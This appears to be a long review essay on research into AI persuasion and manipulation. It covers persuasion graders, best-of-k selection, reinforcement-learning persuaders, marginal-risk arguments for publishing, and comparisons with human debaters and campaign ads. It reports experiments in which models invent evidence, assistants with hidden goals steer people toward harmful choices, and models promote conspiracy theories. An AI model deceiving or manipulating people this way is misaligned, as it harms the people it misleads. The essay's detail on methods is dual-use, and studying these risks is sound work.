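The models that made the most checkable claims were usually the most persuasive. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. The grader seems to have made the Llama models more persuasive partly by increasing the number of claims they made, which rose by 1.15 per conversation.

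Overall, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professionals (a correlation of 0.84). But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was only 62% accurate with the prompt about facts and evidence, compared with 78% with the other prompts. The grader lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 percentage points, although nobody had instructed it to favour falsehoods.

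The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from lying. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would help. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims quickly, but it still leaves people believing something false.

They also estimated how far someone could shift opinions by combining model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations in which that combination should have been most persuasive. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate.

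These effects were measured immediately after the conversation. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again a month later. A conversation with GPT-4o had moved opinions by 8.80 pp, of which 3.17 pp remained. A short written message had moved them by 6.05 pp, of which 3.00 pp remained. Conversation had therefore lost nearly all of its advantage, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a point or two. Slightly more of the effect remained after a second set of conversations with GPT-4o (3.75 of 8.99 pp). The small difference between the lasting effects of messages and conversations is convenient for a propagandist, since it is far easier to get people to read a short message than to argue with a chatbot for nine minutes. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would sit through such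 a conversation otherwise.

### Cheaper substitutes for people

Few groups can afford tens of thousands of recorded conversations, so researchers have looked for other signals to train on. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) built an early example, PersuasionBench, from company posts on Twitter. Marketing departments often post nearly the same message twice in different words, and one version gets many more likes. The team, who worked at Adobe, extracted about 1.57 million pairs from 180 million company posts. The posts in a pair usually had similar content and came from the same account less than 45 days apart. The researchers called the task of turning the less popular version into the more popular one "transsuasion".

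Singh and colleagues trained small models on these pairs and on machine-written explanations of why one post might beat another. By the benchmark's own measures, the small models became more persuasive than models 13 to 100 times larger, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers report that the skill carried over from tweets to websites and debates. They argued that laws that regulate models by the computing power used to train them, as the EU's AI Act partly does, would miss small models trained to persuade.

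The benchmark's weakness is that it measures success by likes. A like shows that someone enjoyed a post or wanted to be seen approving of it, but not that they changed their mind or bought the product, and many likes probably come from people who already agree. The method still appeals to misusers because the data cost almost nothing to collect. Anyone who runs social media accounts can see which of their own posts do well, and fraudsters have an even better signal because they know who paid.

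Cheng and You replaced people altogether, using an approach from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory in which a sender influences a rational receiver only by choosing what information to reveal. In the standard example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. A prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly. The prosecutor could design a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. This test flags 60% of all defendants, and half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone flagged. The judge therefore convicts twice as many people as are guilty, despite knowing exactly how the test works and reasoning correctly.

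In the experiments, the sender and receiver were both language models. The receiver rated a claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", read the sender's message, and rated the claim again. The sender's reward was how far the rating moved in the desired direction, and reinforcement learning trained the sender to increase it. Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B, less than half the size of the small Llama in the *Science* study, on about 2,700 claims, mostly from online debates.

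Training nearly doubled the small model's effect on its receiver over three rounds, but only from 0.21 points to 0.38. In a single round, the trained model moved its receiver by just 0.03 points. The untrained Llama-3.3-70B, which is over twenty times larger, moved its receiver by 0.44 points over three rounds, and DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, by 1.27. Someone seeking to misuse the trained model would have done much better by downloading DeepSeek-R1.

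The improvement carried over to receivers not used in training, so the model had learned more than the quirks of one receiver. But the choice of receiver mattered more than the training did. Even before training, the small model moved a receiver built on Mistral-7B by 1.34 points, more than six times as far as it moved the Llama receiver. Simulated receivers differ so much that it is hard to say which of them, if any, resembles a person. Cheng and You asked 45 people to check 149 transcripts, and these people judged that the receiver usually changed its view in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. But nobody tried to persuade the people themselves.

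Cheng and You acknowledge the dual-use risk and say that their framework concerns truthful persuasion that benefits the receiver. Their theory assumes that the sender reports results honestly, but the reward in their experiments depends only on the receiver's final view. A false message gets the same reward as an equally persuasive true one, so the training itself does not keep the model honest.

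### Does measurement help defenders more?

Pauli and colleagues argue that the ability to measure persuasive language helps people notice it and limit its effects more than it helps them produce it. They compare this to a defence of rhetoric that goes back to Aristotle, which holds that rhetoric can serve good or bad ends, but that people who know it are better at spotting its tricks and the fallacies in an argument.

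The claim is plausible for Pauli and colleagues' own grader. It measures persuasive style, which may have little to do with effect, and someone who wants persuasive-sounding text can ask a chatbot for it. The grader's measurements can also help a company that wants a neutral assistant choose its settings. When the researchers asked models to paraphrase a text, with no mention of persuasion, the models usually made it sound less persuasive. When they told Llama 3 that it was a journalist for a tabloid magazine, its paraphrases sounded more persuasive than the originals.

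In one experiment, human raters nearly always agreed that models had succeeded when the models were told to make a text less persuasive. The raters agreed less often when the task was to make it more persuasive, and for posts from a Reddit debating forum they agreed no more often than chance. Generators evidently fail fairly often at making text more persuasive, and a misuser could use a grader to discard the failures.

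The comparison with rhetoric is also weaker than it looks. Someone who studies rhetoric learns to recognise a trick wherever it appears. A grader gives its user a number, and to protect the public someone has to run it on other people's messages, most of which are innocent. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a detector catches 95% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The false-alarm rate is realistic, since the detector that Pi and colleagues tested on malicious assistants had about the same one. In 100,000 messages:

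- 100 are manipulative, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are innocent, and the detector flags 1,998 of them.

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts (about 4.5%) are correct. A platform that deleted every flagged message would remove about 21 innocent ones for each manipulative one.

A misuser with the same detector does not risk accusing innocent people, because they wrote all the drafts themselves. They need only a ranking that is somewhat better than chance. If the grader ranks two drafts in the wrong order, the misuser ends up with a slightly weaker message.

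This asymmetry depends on how the defender uses the grader. If a moderator checks only messages that users have reported, and one in five of those is manipulative, about 92% of the same detector's alerts are correct. A chatbot developer is in an even better position because, like the misuser, the developer controls the generator and can choose between its drafts. The formula for best-of-*k* selection applies equally to picking the least manipulative reply. Graders therefore help people who control the drafts much more than people who have to police text written by others.

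Graders trained on changes of opinion are harder to defend in this way. They are trained to predict whether people change their minds, whatever the method, so they would be poor detectors of manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive conversations were full of information, so a filter built on such a grader would flag a well-sourced argument as readily as a misleading one. A company could still use the grader to measure how persuasive its models are, or to train them to push less hard.

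## Why do researchers argue that the added risk is small?

To say that a piece of research adds little risk is to compare two situations. In one, people have the new model, dataset or method, and in the other, called the baseline, they do not. The marginal risk is the difference in expected harm:

marginal risk = expected harm with the artefact − expected harm at the baseline

"Marginal" here means "additional", as in economics, so a marginal risk can be large. It can also be negative, if a release helps defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the open release of AI models by its marginal risk, and its definition of the term covers both increases and decreases in risk.

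Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, split expected harm into three factors:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Researchers designed the formula for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it works equally well for manipulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) further divides the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one makes.

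Suppose fraudsters send a million messages a year, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each victim loses $500. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. A tool that makes the messages 10% more effective adds $50,000, while one that makes them no better but halves the work, so that the fraudsters send twice as many, adds $500,000. Kronfeld and colleagues' claim that their system mainly adds convenience is not very reassuring, because convenience can increase the number of attempts.

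A small percentage increase can also be large in absolute terms. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion), so a 1% increase would add about $5 billion a year.

### Naming a risk without weighing it

Many papers name a possible misuse but make no comparison. *I understand your perspective* advises developers against using its findings for harmful persuasion but does not estimate how much the findings would help them do so.

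In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) altered a Llama model's internal activity as it wrote to shift the tone of the text, for example from formal to casual. In 92.8% of blind comparisons, an AI judge found the altered text closer to the target tone. They warn in their ethics section that similar techniques could make messages "more persuasive, emotionally manipulative, or misleading". But a misuser can also ask the model directly for the tone they want, and the experiment did not test this. The prompt always requested a tone other than the target, and the comparison texts came from the unaltered model or from alterations in other directions. We therefore cannot tell whether the technique would give a misuser anything beyond what prompting already provides.

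Researchers who argue that their work adds little risk rely on five arguments. Ethics statements often combine them, but the arguments need separating because each depends on different facts.

### People already manipulate each other

People wrote propaganda and scams long before AI. If manipulators were already doing nearly as much as they wanted to, and nearly as well as AI would allow, then AI would add little risk. Evidence that AI attracts people who previously lacked the skill or the time would refute the argument.

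Fake sexual images show how the argument can fail. People had long made them with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram, which used older AI techniques, had produced more than 100,000. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, nevertheless judged that open-weight image models add considerable risk. These models are much easier for non-experts to use than Photoshop, and people can fine-tune them to depict a particular person. Manipulative text may be different, since writing a deceptive message takes less skill than faking a photograph, but researchers would have to check this claim about skill and cost.

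### Existing models already do it when asked

*When Agents Persuade* (2026), a study of propaganda written by language models, says it "may only be marginally helpful" to malicious actors because the tasks in its experiment were trivial. The reasoning behind such statements is sound, within limits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly states that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

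The argument that the capability is not new applies only if misusers can get equally good results, at about the same cost, from a model they can already use. It would be refuted if the new artefact outperformed a well-prompted existing model in a direct test. Few people run such tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

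Existing models' behavior also changes. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tests whether leading models try to persuade people on harmful topics. After its researchers told AI companies about the results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts, and newer models made almost none in preliminary tests. If a paper had argued that it added little risk because Gemini already made such attempts, that argument would have gone out of date.

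The argument is stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. It is also stronger for text that looks innocent. A phishing email can have the same wording as an honest one and be malicious only because of its link, which may be added after the model writes the text. A company could hardly stop its model from writing such emails without also blocking ordinary marketing.

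Even where the argument holds, it is not enough to decide whether to release something. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration uses marginal risk to assess open-weight models, but warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

### The method is generic or public

Sahin, Cevher and colleagues (2026) describe the misuse risks of their method as "inherited from the underlying models", since they release no new model, dataset or deployed system. Their paper, *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, covers language models that fill in several words of a text at once. The method chooses words that the model can safely fill in together, and it raised accuracy on mathematics and coding tests by about 9 to 10 percentage points on average when the model was working fast.

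Calling a harm "inherited" explains where it comes from, but not how much of it there will be. Sahin and colleagues concede that faster or better generation could indirectly increase misuse such as automated spam. The increase from their method is probably tiny, because the method is general and none of their tests involved persuasion. The same claim would need more support in a paper about manipulation.

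The argument holds only if a misuser could easily assemble the same thing from public parts. It would be wrong if competent people with only those parts failed or needed months. It may also apply to only some parts of a project. Best-of-*k* selection is a public technique, for example, but the recorded conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their grader were expensive to collect. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026), which generates disinformation in order to find more of it, points out that it uses only models already available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It then asks whether researchers should publicly release models fine-tuned to write disinformation. Such a model would save a misuser more work than a description of the method would.

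Research findings can also help people who want to manipulate others. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to study how persuasion develops in a conversation. The paper calls its risks "minimal" because it creates no system for generating persuasive text and no new dataset. It then adds that the probes reveal how persuasion strategies interact with personality traits, which could help someone target particular psychological profiles.

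### Text is not the bottleneck

Besides text, a propagandist needs accounts, an audience and a way past moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think that distribution probably costs more than writing in disinformation campaigns. If so, cheaper text changes little. For example, if writing made up 5% of a campaign's costs and AI made it free, the same budget would pay for only about 5% more posts.

The argument is much weaker for research that makes text more persuasive. Anterola and colleagues treat some cyberattacks as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and multiply their probabilities. We can do the same for a propaganda post. Say it has a 10% chance of getting past moderators, a 20% chance of then reaching someone undecided, and a 5% chance of then persuading that person. The overall chance is 0.1%. Doubling the chance of persuasion doubles the overall chance to 0.2%, even though moderation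 and reach are still obstacles.

The argument therefore holds only if writing is a small share of a campaign's cost and the research makes text cheaper without making it more effective. If a campaign switched to AI text with the same accounts and budget, and then grew substantially or changed more minds, that would be evidence against the argument. The argument is also weaker for fraud, since a scammer who talks to one victim for weeks may spend most of their effort on writing.

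### Publication helps defenders more

Another argument is that publishing evaluation techniques helps safety researchers recognise potential harm. If so, publication could reduce the total risk rather than add slightly to it. *DialToM* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests how well models can predict the course of a conversation from the speakers' states of mind. It acknowledges that such systems could optimise manipulation, but says that concealing evaluation techniques "simply blinds the AI safety community to potential harm". Akbulut and colleagues also published their testing materials, to encourage others to adopt their way of measuring manipulation.

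For this argument to hold, defenders must use what researchers publish and benefit from it more than misusers do. Records showing that few defenders used it, or that misusers used it heavily, would refute the argument. It would also fail as a case for full publication if defenders could get the same benefit from a restricted release. Gemini's behaviour changed after a disclosure to AI companies, which researchers can make without releasing anything to the public.

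*Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection* (2026) offers its dataset of manipulated media only to vetted researchers who sign an agreement, and withholds the prompts and the software that generated the examples. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) publishes a benchmark that includes persuasive false narratives and asks people not to use it for unsupervised training, though a misuser can ignore the request. *SELF-PERCEPT* declares its dataset "strictly for non-commercial use" but plans to release it under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use.

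The argument has a better record in computer security. When researchers publish a flaw in a program, the maker can repair it, and defenders can run flaw-finding tools on their own systems before attackers do. People's susceptibility to flattery can't be repaired with a software update, so publishing a manipulation technique helps mainly if companies train their models not to use it, or if people learn to recognise it.

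### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose a more systematic, six-step way to assess such claims for open foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models with publicly available weights. They checked how well earlier studies covered these steps, choosing one study for each of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, voice-cloning scams and disinformation. For disinformation, they chose a 2023 paper by Musser on how far language models reduce the cost of propaganda.

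| Step | What it asks | How the disinformation paper did |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | Clear: propagandists could produce content cheaply |
| Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models? | Partial: examples of Chinese and Russian campaigns, but little on their effects |
| Existing defences | How well do current protections work? | Missing: some mention of companies' efforts, but not of how effective they are |
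| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add to this? | Missing: evidence of cheaper text, but not that it works, gets past defences or is the main cost |
| Ease of defence | How could defences adapt? | Partial: covers monitoring by AI companies, but not what social media platforms could do |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the conclusion depend on? | Clear: states its assumptions about users and costs |

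The analysis was incomplete in every study except the one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, six of the seven in all. Kapoor and colleagues emphasise that an incomplete analysis does not make a study wrong. It means only that the study does not, on its own, show that open models increase the risk.

A gap in the evidence does not show that the risk is low. Some readers of Kapoor and colleagues' paper took "marginal risk" to mean a minor risk. The researchers clarified that they meant the added risk compared with closed models and other technology such as the internet, and they agreed that people should assess it proactively. The paper's main finding is that the evidence was insufficient in most cases, so anyone who cites it as evidence that AI disinformation is harmless has misread it.

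Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps for two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and better tools also help defenders. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake intimate images, and saw no easy defence against them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. According to NTIA, one reason is that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its release.

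Completing all six steps would not tell researchers whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

### A worked example

Suppose a university group wants to publish a grader trained on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The data are easy to get. The collection that *I understand your perspective* analysed is public and has 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments. Similar graders also exist. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) used data from the same forum to develop a model that predicts persuasion. It says this presents a "dual-use dilemma" but does not estimate the risk. The figures that follow are invented.

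The threat is a contractor who posts political replies for paying clients, using an open-weight model and 500 fake accounts. The contractor would have the model write twelve drafts of each reply and post the one the grader scores highest (best-of-*k* selection).

To estimate the existing risk, the group assumes that the contractor already posts 200,000 replies a year. The platform already removes half of them before anyone reads them, based on how the accounts behave, so better wording would not change that. Each of the other 100,000 replies reaches one undecided reader, and 1% of these readers, or 1,000 people a year, change their minds.

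To measure marginal risk, the group has to run an experiment. It should not rely on ChangeMyView users, who have asked to be challenged and may be unusually open to persuasion. The group shows each reader a random draft, the draft an ordinary chatbot ranks highest, or the draft the new grader ranks highest. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose 1%, 1.1% and 1.15% of readers change their minds, respectively. The grader then adds 150 changed minds a year compared with random drafts, but only 50 compared with the chatbot, which the contractor could already use.

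The experiment also cannot show whether the release would attract new misusers. If the release led one more contractor of the same size to start work, that contractor would change 1,150 minds a year, 23 times the 50 added by better selection.

The platform would gain little defence from running the grader itself, because the grader would flag good arguments by real users. It could instead check identities more strictly or limit how often new accounts post. The group could also keep the grader on its own server and cut off anyone who abuses it, but this would not work once people have downloaded a copy.

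Finally, the group has to state its uncertainty, much of which is statistical. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.1% and 1.15% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 700,000 readers in each condition. With 2,000 readers it would very probably find no significant difference, and might mistake that for evidence that the grader adds no risk. It would need fewer readers if they rated their opinions on a 0–100 scale, but no experiment on readers can measure how many new contractors the release would attract.

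## Is AI better at persuasion than people and existing methods?

Two of the arguments for low added risk are that people already manipulate each other and that existing models already do it when asked. Experiments can test both. An AI system might be better than a person at persuasion because it changes more minds per conversation, changes them at lower cost, or reaches more people, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

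### Debaters and canvassers

Until recently, AI seemed about as persuasive as people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which the two were about equal on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

Newer models do better. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with progressively stronger human opponents in four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems were commercial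 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prompted to argue from information. The effects below are relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
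| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The humans were selected for skill or experience and had good reasons to try hard. The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and only about the top tenth faced the AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics by vote, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Even so, none of the individual debaters or members of the public had an estimated effect above the AI average.

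Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of them practise against the AI, read its prompt, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. These debaters then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

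Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made much more difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed eliminated its lead over the coached debaters (0.0 pp, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) and cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to help too.

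The AI's advantage therefore seems to lie in how much it can write during a conversation, and there is little sign that it has persuasive techniques that champion debaters lack. This makes the result somewhat less general than the title suggests. The experiment's software blocked copying and pasting, to stop people from using AI, and did not let them type while waiting for a reply. A human campaigner with a file of prepared answers might close some of the gap. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants and could not use their faces or voices, as canvassers normally can. But influence operations and many frauds take place over social media, messaging apps and email, where an operator has no reason to slow the AI down.

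In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Relative to the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, although an earlier version of the paper put it at nearly three times. This multiple is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence difference is more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

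Giving away pennies of an unexpected bonus is very different from changing a vote or handing over savings. Text that changes people's opinions may not change their actions either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. If so, a grader trained on changes of opinion might be a poor guide for someone who wants money or votes.

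Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp and the humans' from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp. The effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters a good deal to a campaign that needs people to hold a view until election day, but very little to a fraudster who needs only one quick payment.

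Some direct evidence comes from a simulated scam in which the fraudster builds a relationship with the victim before asking for an investment. Prada (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that participants trusted the chatbot more than the human operators and were more likely to do what it asked.

### Campaign advertising

Campaigns rarely persuade voters through long written conversations, but they spend heavily on advertising. An operator deciding whether to use AI would therefore want to know how it compares with advertising as well as with human persuaders.

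*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports four preregistered experiments that tested chatbots during real election campaigns: the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the three national elections, participants had a short conversation with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 participants took part, and conversations lasted about six minutes. The AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Some effects elsewhere were larger. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) puts the shift among opposition voters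 at 10 points or more in many cases, across this study and the *Science* one. Roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

Lin and colleagues describe these effects as larger than those typically observed from video advertisements, but they are comparing their results with earlier research, as their own participants did not watch ads. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that campaign ads move a candidate's favourability by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale, and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. On a 0–100 scale, 0.049 points is about 1.2, so the shift among Trump voters was roughly three times as large. The conversion is crude because the questions differed and the ad figure is an average over all viewers. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew that the AI would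 try to persuade them, and the publisher's summary (Nature Asia, 2025) cautions that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real political environments.

A fairer test compares ads and chatbots using the same kind of participants. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, did this in two experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, participants either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that they should. The chatbot moved opinions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. The difference between the chatbot and the video was not statistically significant at either point.

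The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The share of people who supported the position rose equally among those who talked with the model and those who watched an ad, and the ads did slightly better on the five-point scale. Because an ad takes a fraction of the time of a conversation, the ads were more efficient.

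*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven later models on two issues and found them more persuasive than standard campaign ads. The effects were substantially larger when the models argued for a policy (the Democratic position) than when they argued against it. An ethics statement that cites the 2025 result to show that AI is no more persuasive than existing methods is therefore out of date.

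### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues also estimated in their preprint that using chatbots in a campaign would cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports $48–75 from the published version. These figures depend mostly on one assumption, so they don't show that AI is cheaper.

The calculation divides the cost of reaching one person by the chance of persuading them. Both the chatbot and the video raised support by about 5 percentage points after a month, so Chen and colleagues started from a 5% chance for each. They then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain in the real world, where people barely look at ads that interrupt what they want to watch. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which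 reduces the video's effect to 0.05 percentage points, and did not discount the chatbot's effect.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an ad on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad that offers $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

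The chatbot costs come from small trials. The first Meta campaign, for example, cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. The YouTube price of $50 per 1,000 views comes from campaign practitioners and reflects the 2024 election, whereas Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10.

Changing the discount reverses the result. If ads keep 14% of their experimental effect, as the median expert thought, a persuaded voter costs about $7. Ads become cheaper than the cheapest chatbot method once they keep more than about 2%. The chatbot figures are also optimistic, because Chen and colleagues found that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did. If the true effect were half as large, the chatbot costs would double to roughly $96–147.

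Some difference in the discount is reasonable, because a person who types replies to a chatbot is paying attention and a person waiting for a video to start may not be. But a hundredfold difference is the most favourable to AI that any of the experts' answers allow. Chen and colleagues present the calculation as a bounding exercise. It shows that chatbots *could* be cheaper than ads under favourable assumptions, but gives no strong reason to think they are. The calculation also counts anyone who comes to support a policy as a vote won, which makes both methods look better than they are.

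Ads are also easier to scale. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which on the same pessimistic assumption would persuade 21,000 of them. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, and talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Meta has a far larger audience, but only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. That is slightly fewer per person shown an ad than on YouTube, and the estimate assumes that other organisations' invitations would work as well as a university's.

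### What manipulative tactics add to a plain instruction

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether giving a model manipulative tactics works better than giving it only a goal. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. One assistant tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering the participant towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus established psychological strategies, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

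The hidden goal made a large difference, and the strategies added nothing measurable. In the financial decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the helpful assistant, 61.4% with the assistant that had only a goal, and 59.6% with the one that also had strategies. In the emotional decisions the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but the effect sizes in the results section match the numbers here.)

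The experiment is too small to show that strategies are useless. Each group had about 40 people, who each made three decisions. Even if we treat the decisions as independent, the financial comparison between the two manipulative assistants has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Participants' ratings of the harmful option rose more with the strategic assistant than with the one that had only a goal in the financial scenarios, but less in the emotional ones. The strategies may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants who met the strategic assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the one with only a goal and none for the helpful one.

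In other experiments, too, elaborate technique mattered less than having a side to argue. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailoring messages to the reader nor drawing the reader into an exchange was clearly more persuasive than a generic AI message. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, explicitly telling a model to argue a side sharply increased its persuasive effect, while an ordinary informational chat had no detectable effect.

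*Just the Facts* (2026), which studies AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, appears to contradict this, because removing the instruction to persuade did not detectably weaken the effect, and belief still fell by 11.6 points. But the model could still offer facts and counterarguments against the theory, so in practice it still argued for one side. Asking for the shortest replies that would still persuade roughly halved the length of the conversation, also without detectably weakening the effect, which suggests that length matters less on this subject than in the contest with debaters.

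These results support the argument that existing models already write manipulative text when asked, at least for lists of psychological tactics, but they do not cover every kind of prompt. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a prompt to use facts and evidence beat a plain instruction to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports that such prompts made some models more persuasive and others less so. Someone who wanted to misuse a model would therefore have to test the prompt on that model.

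The argument also requires the model to comply. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Several leading models, with their standard safeguards and permission to lie, substantially raised belief in the theories when arguing for them and lowered it when arguing against them, with no consistent advantage for the truth. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories, and instructing the other models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting them. Someone misusing AI can leave out that instruction and choose a model that complies, but only as long as such models are available.

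### Hidden and open persuasion

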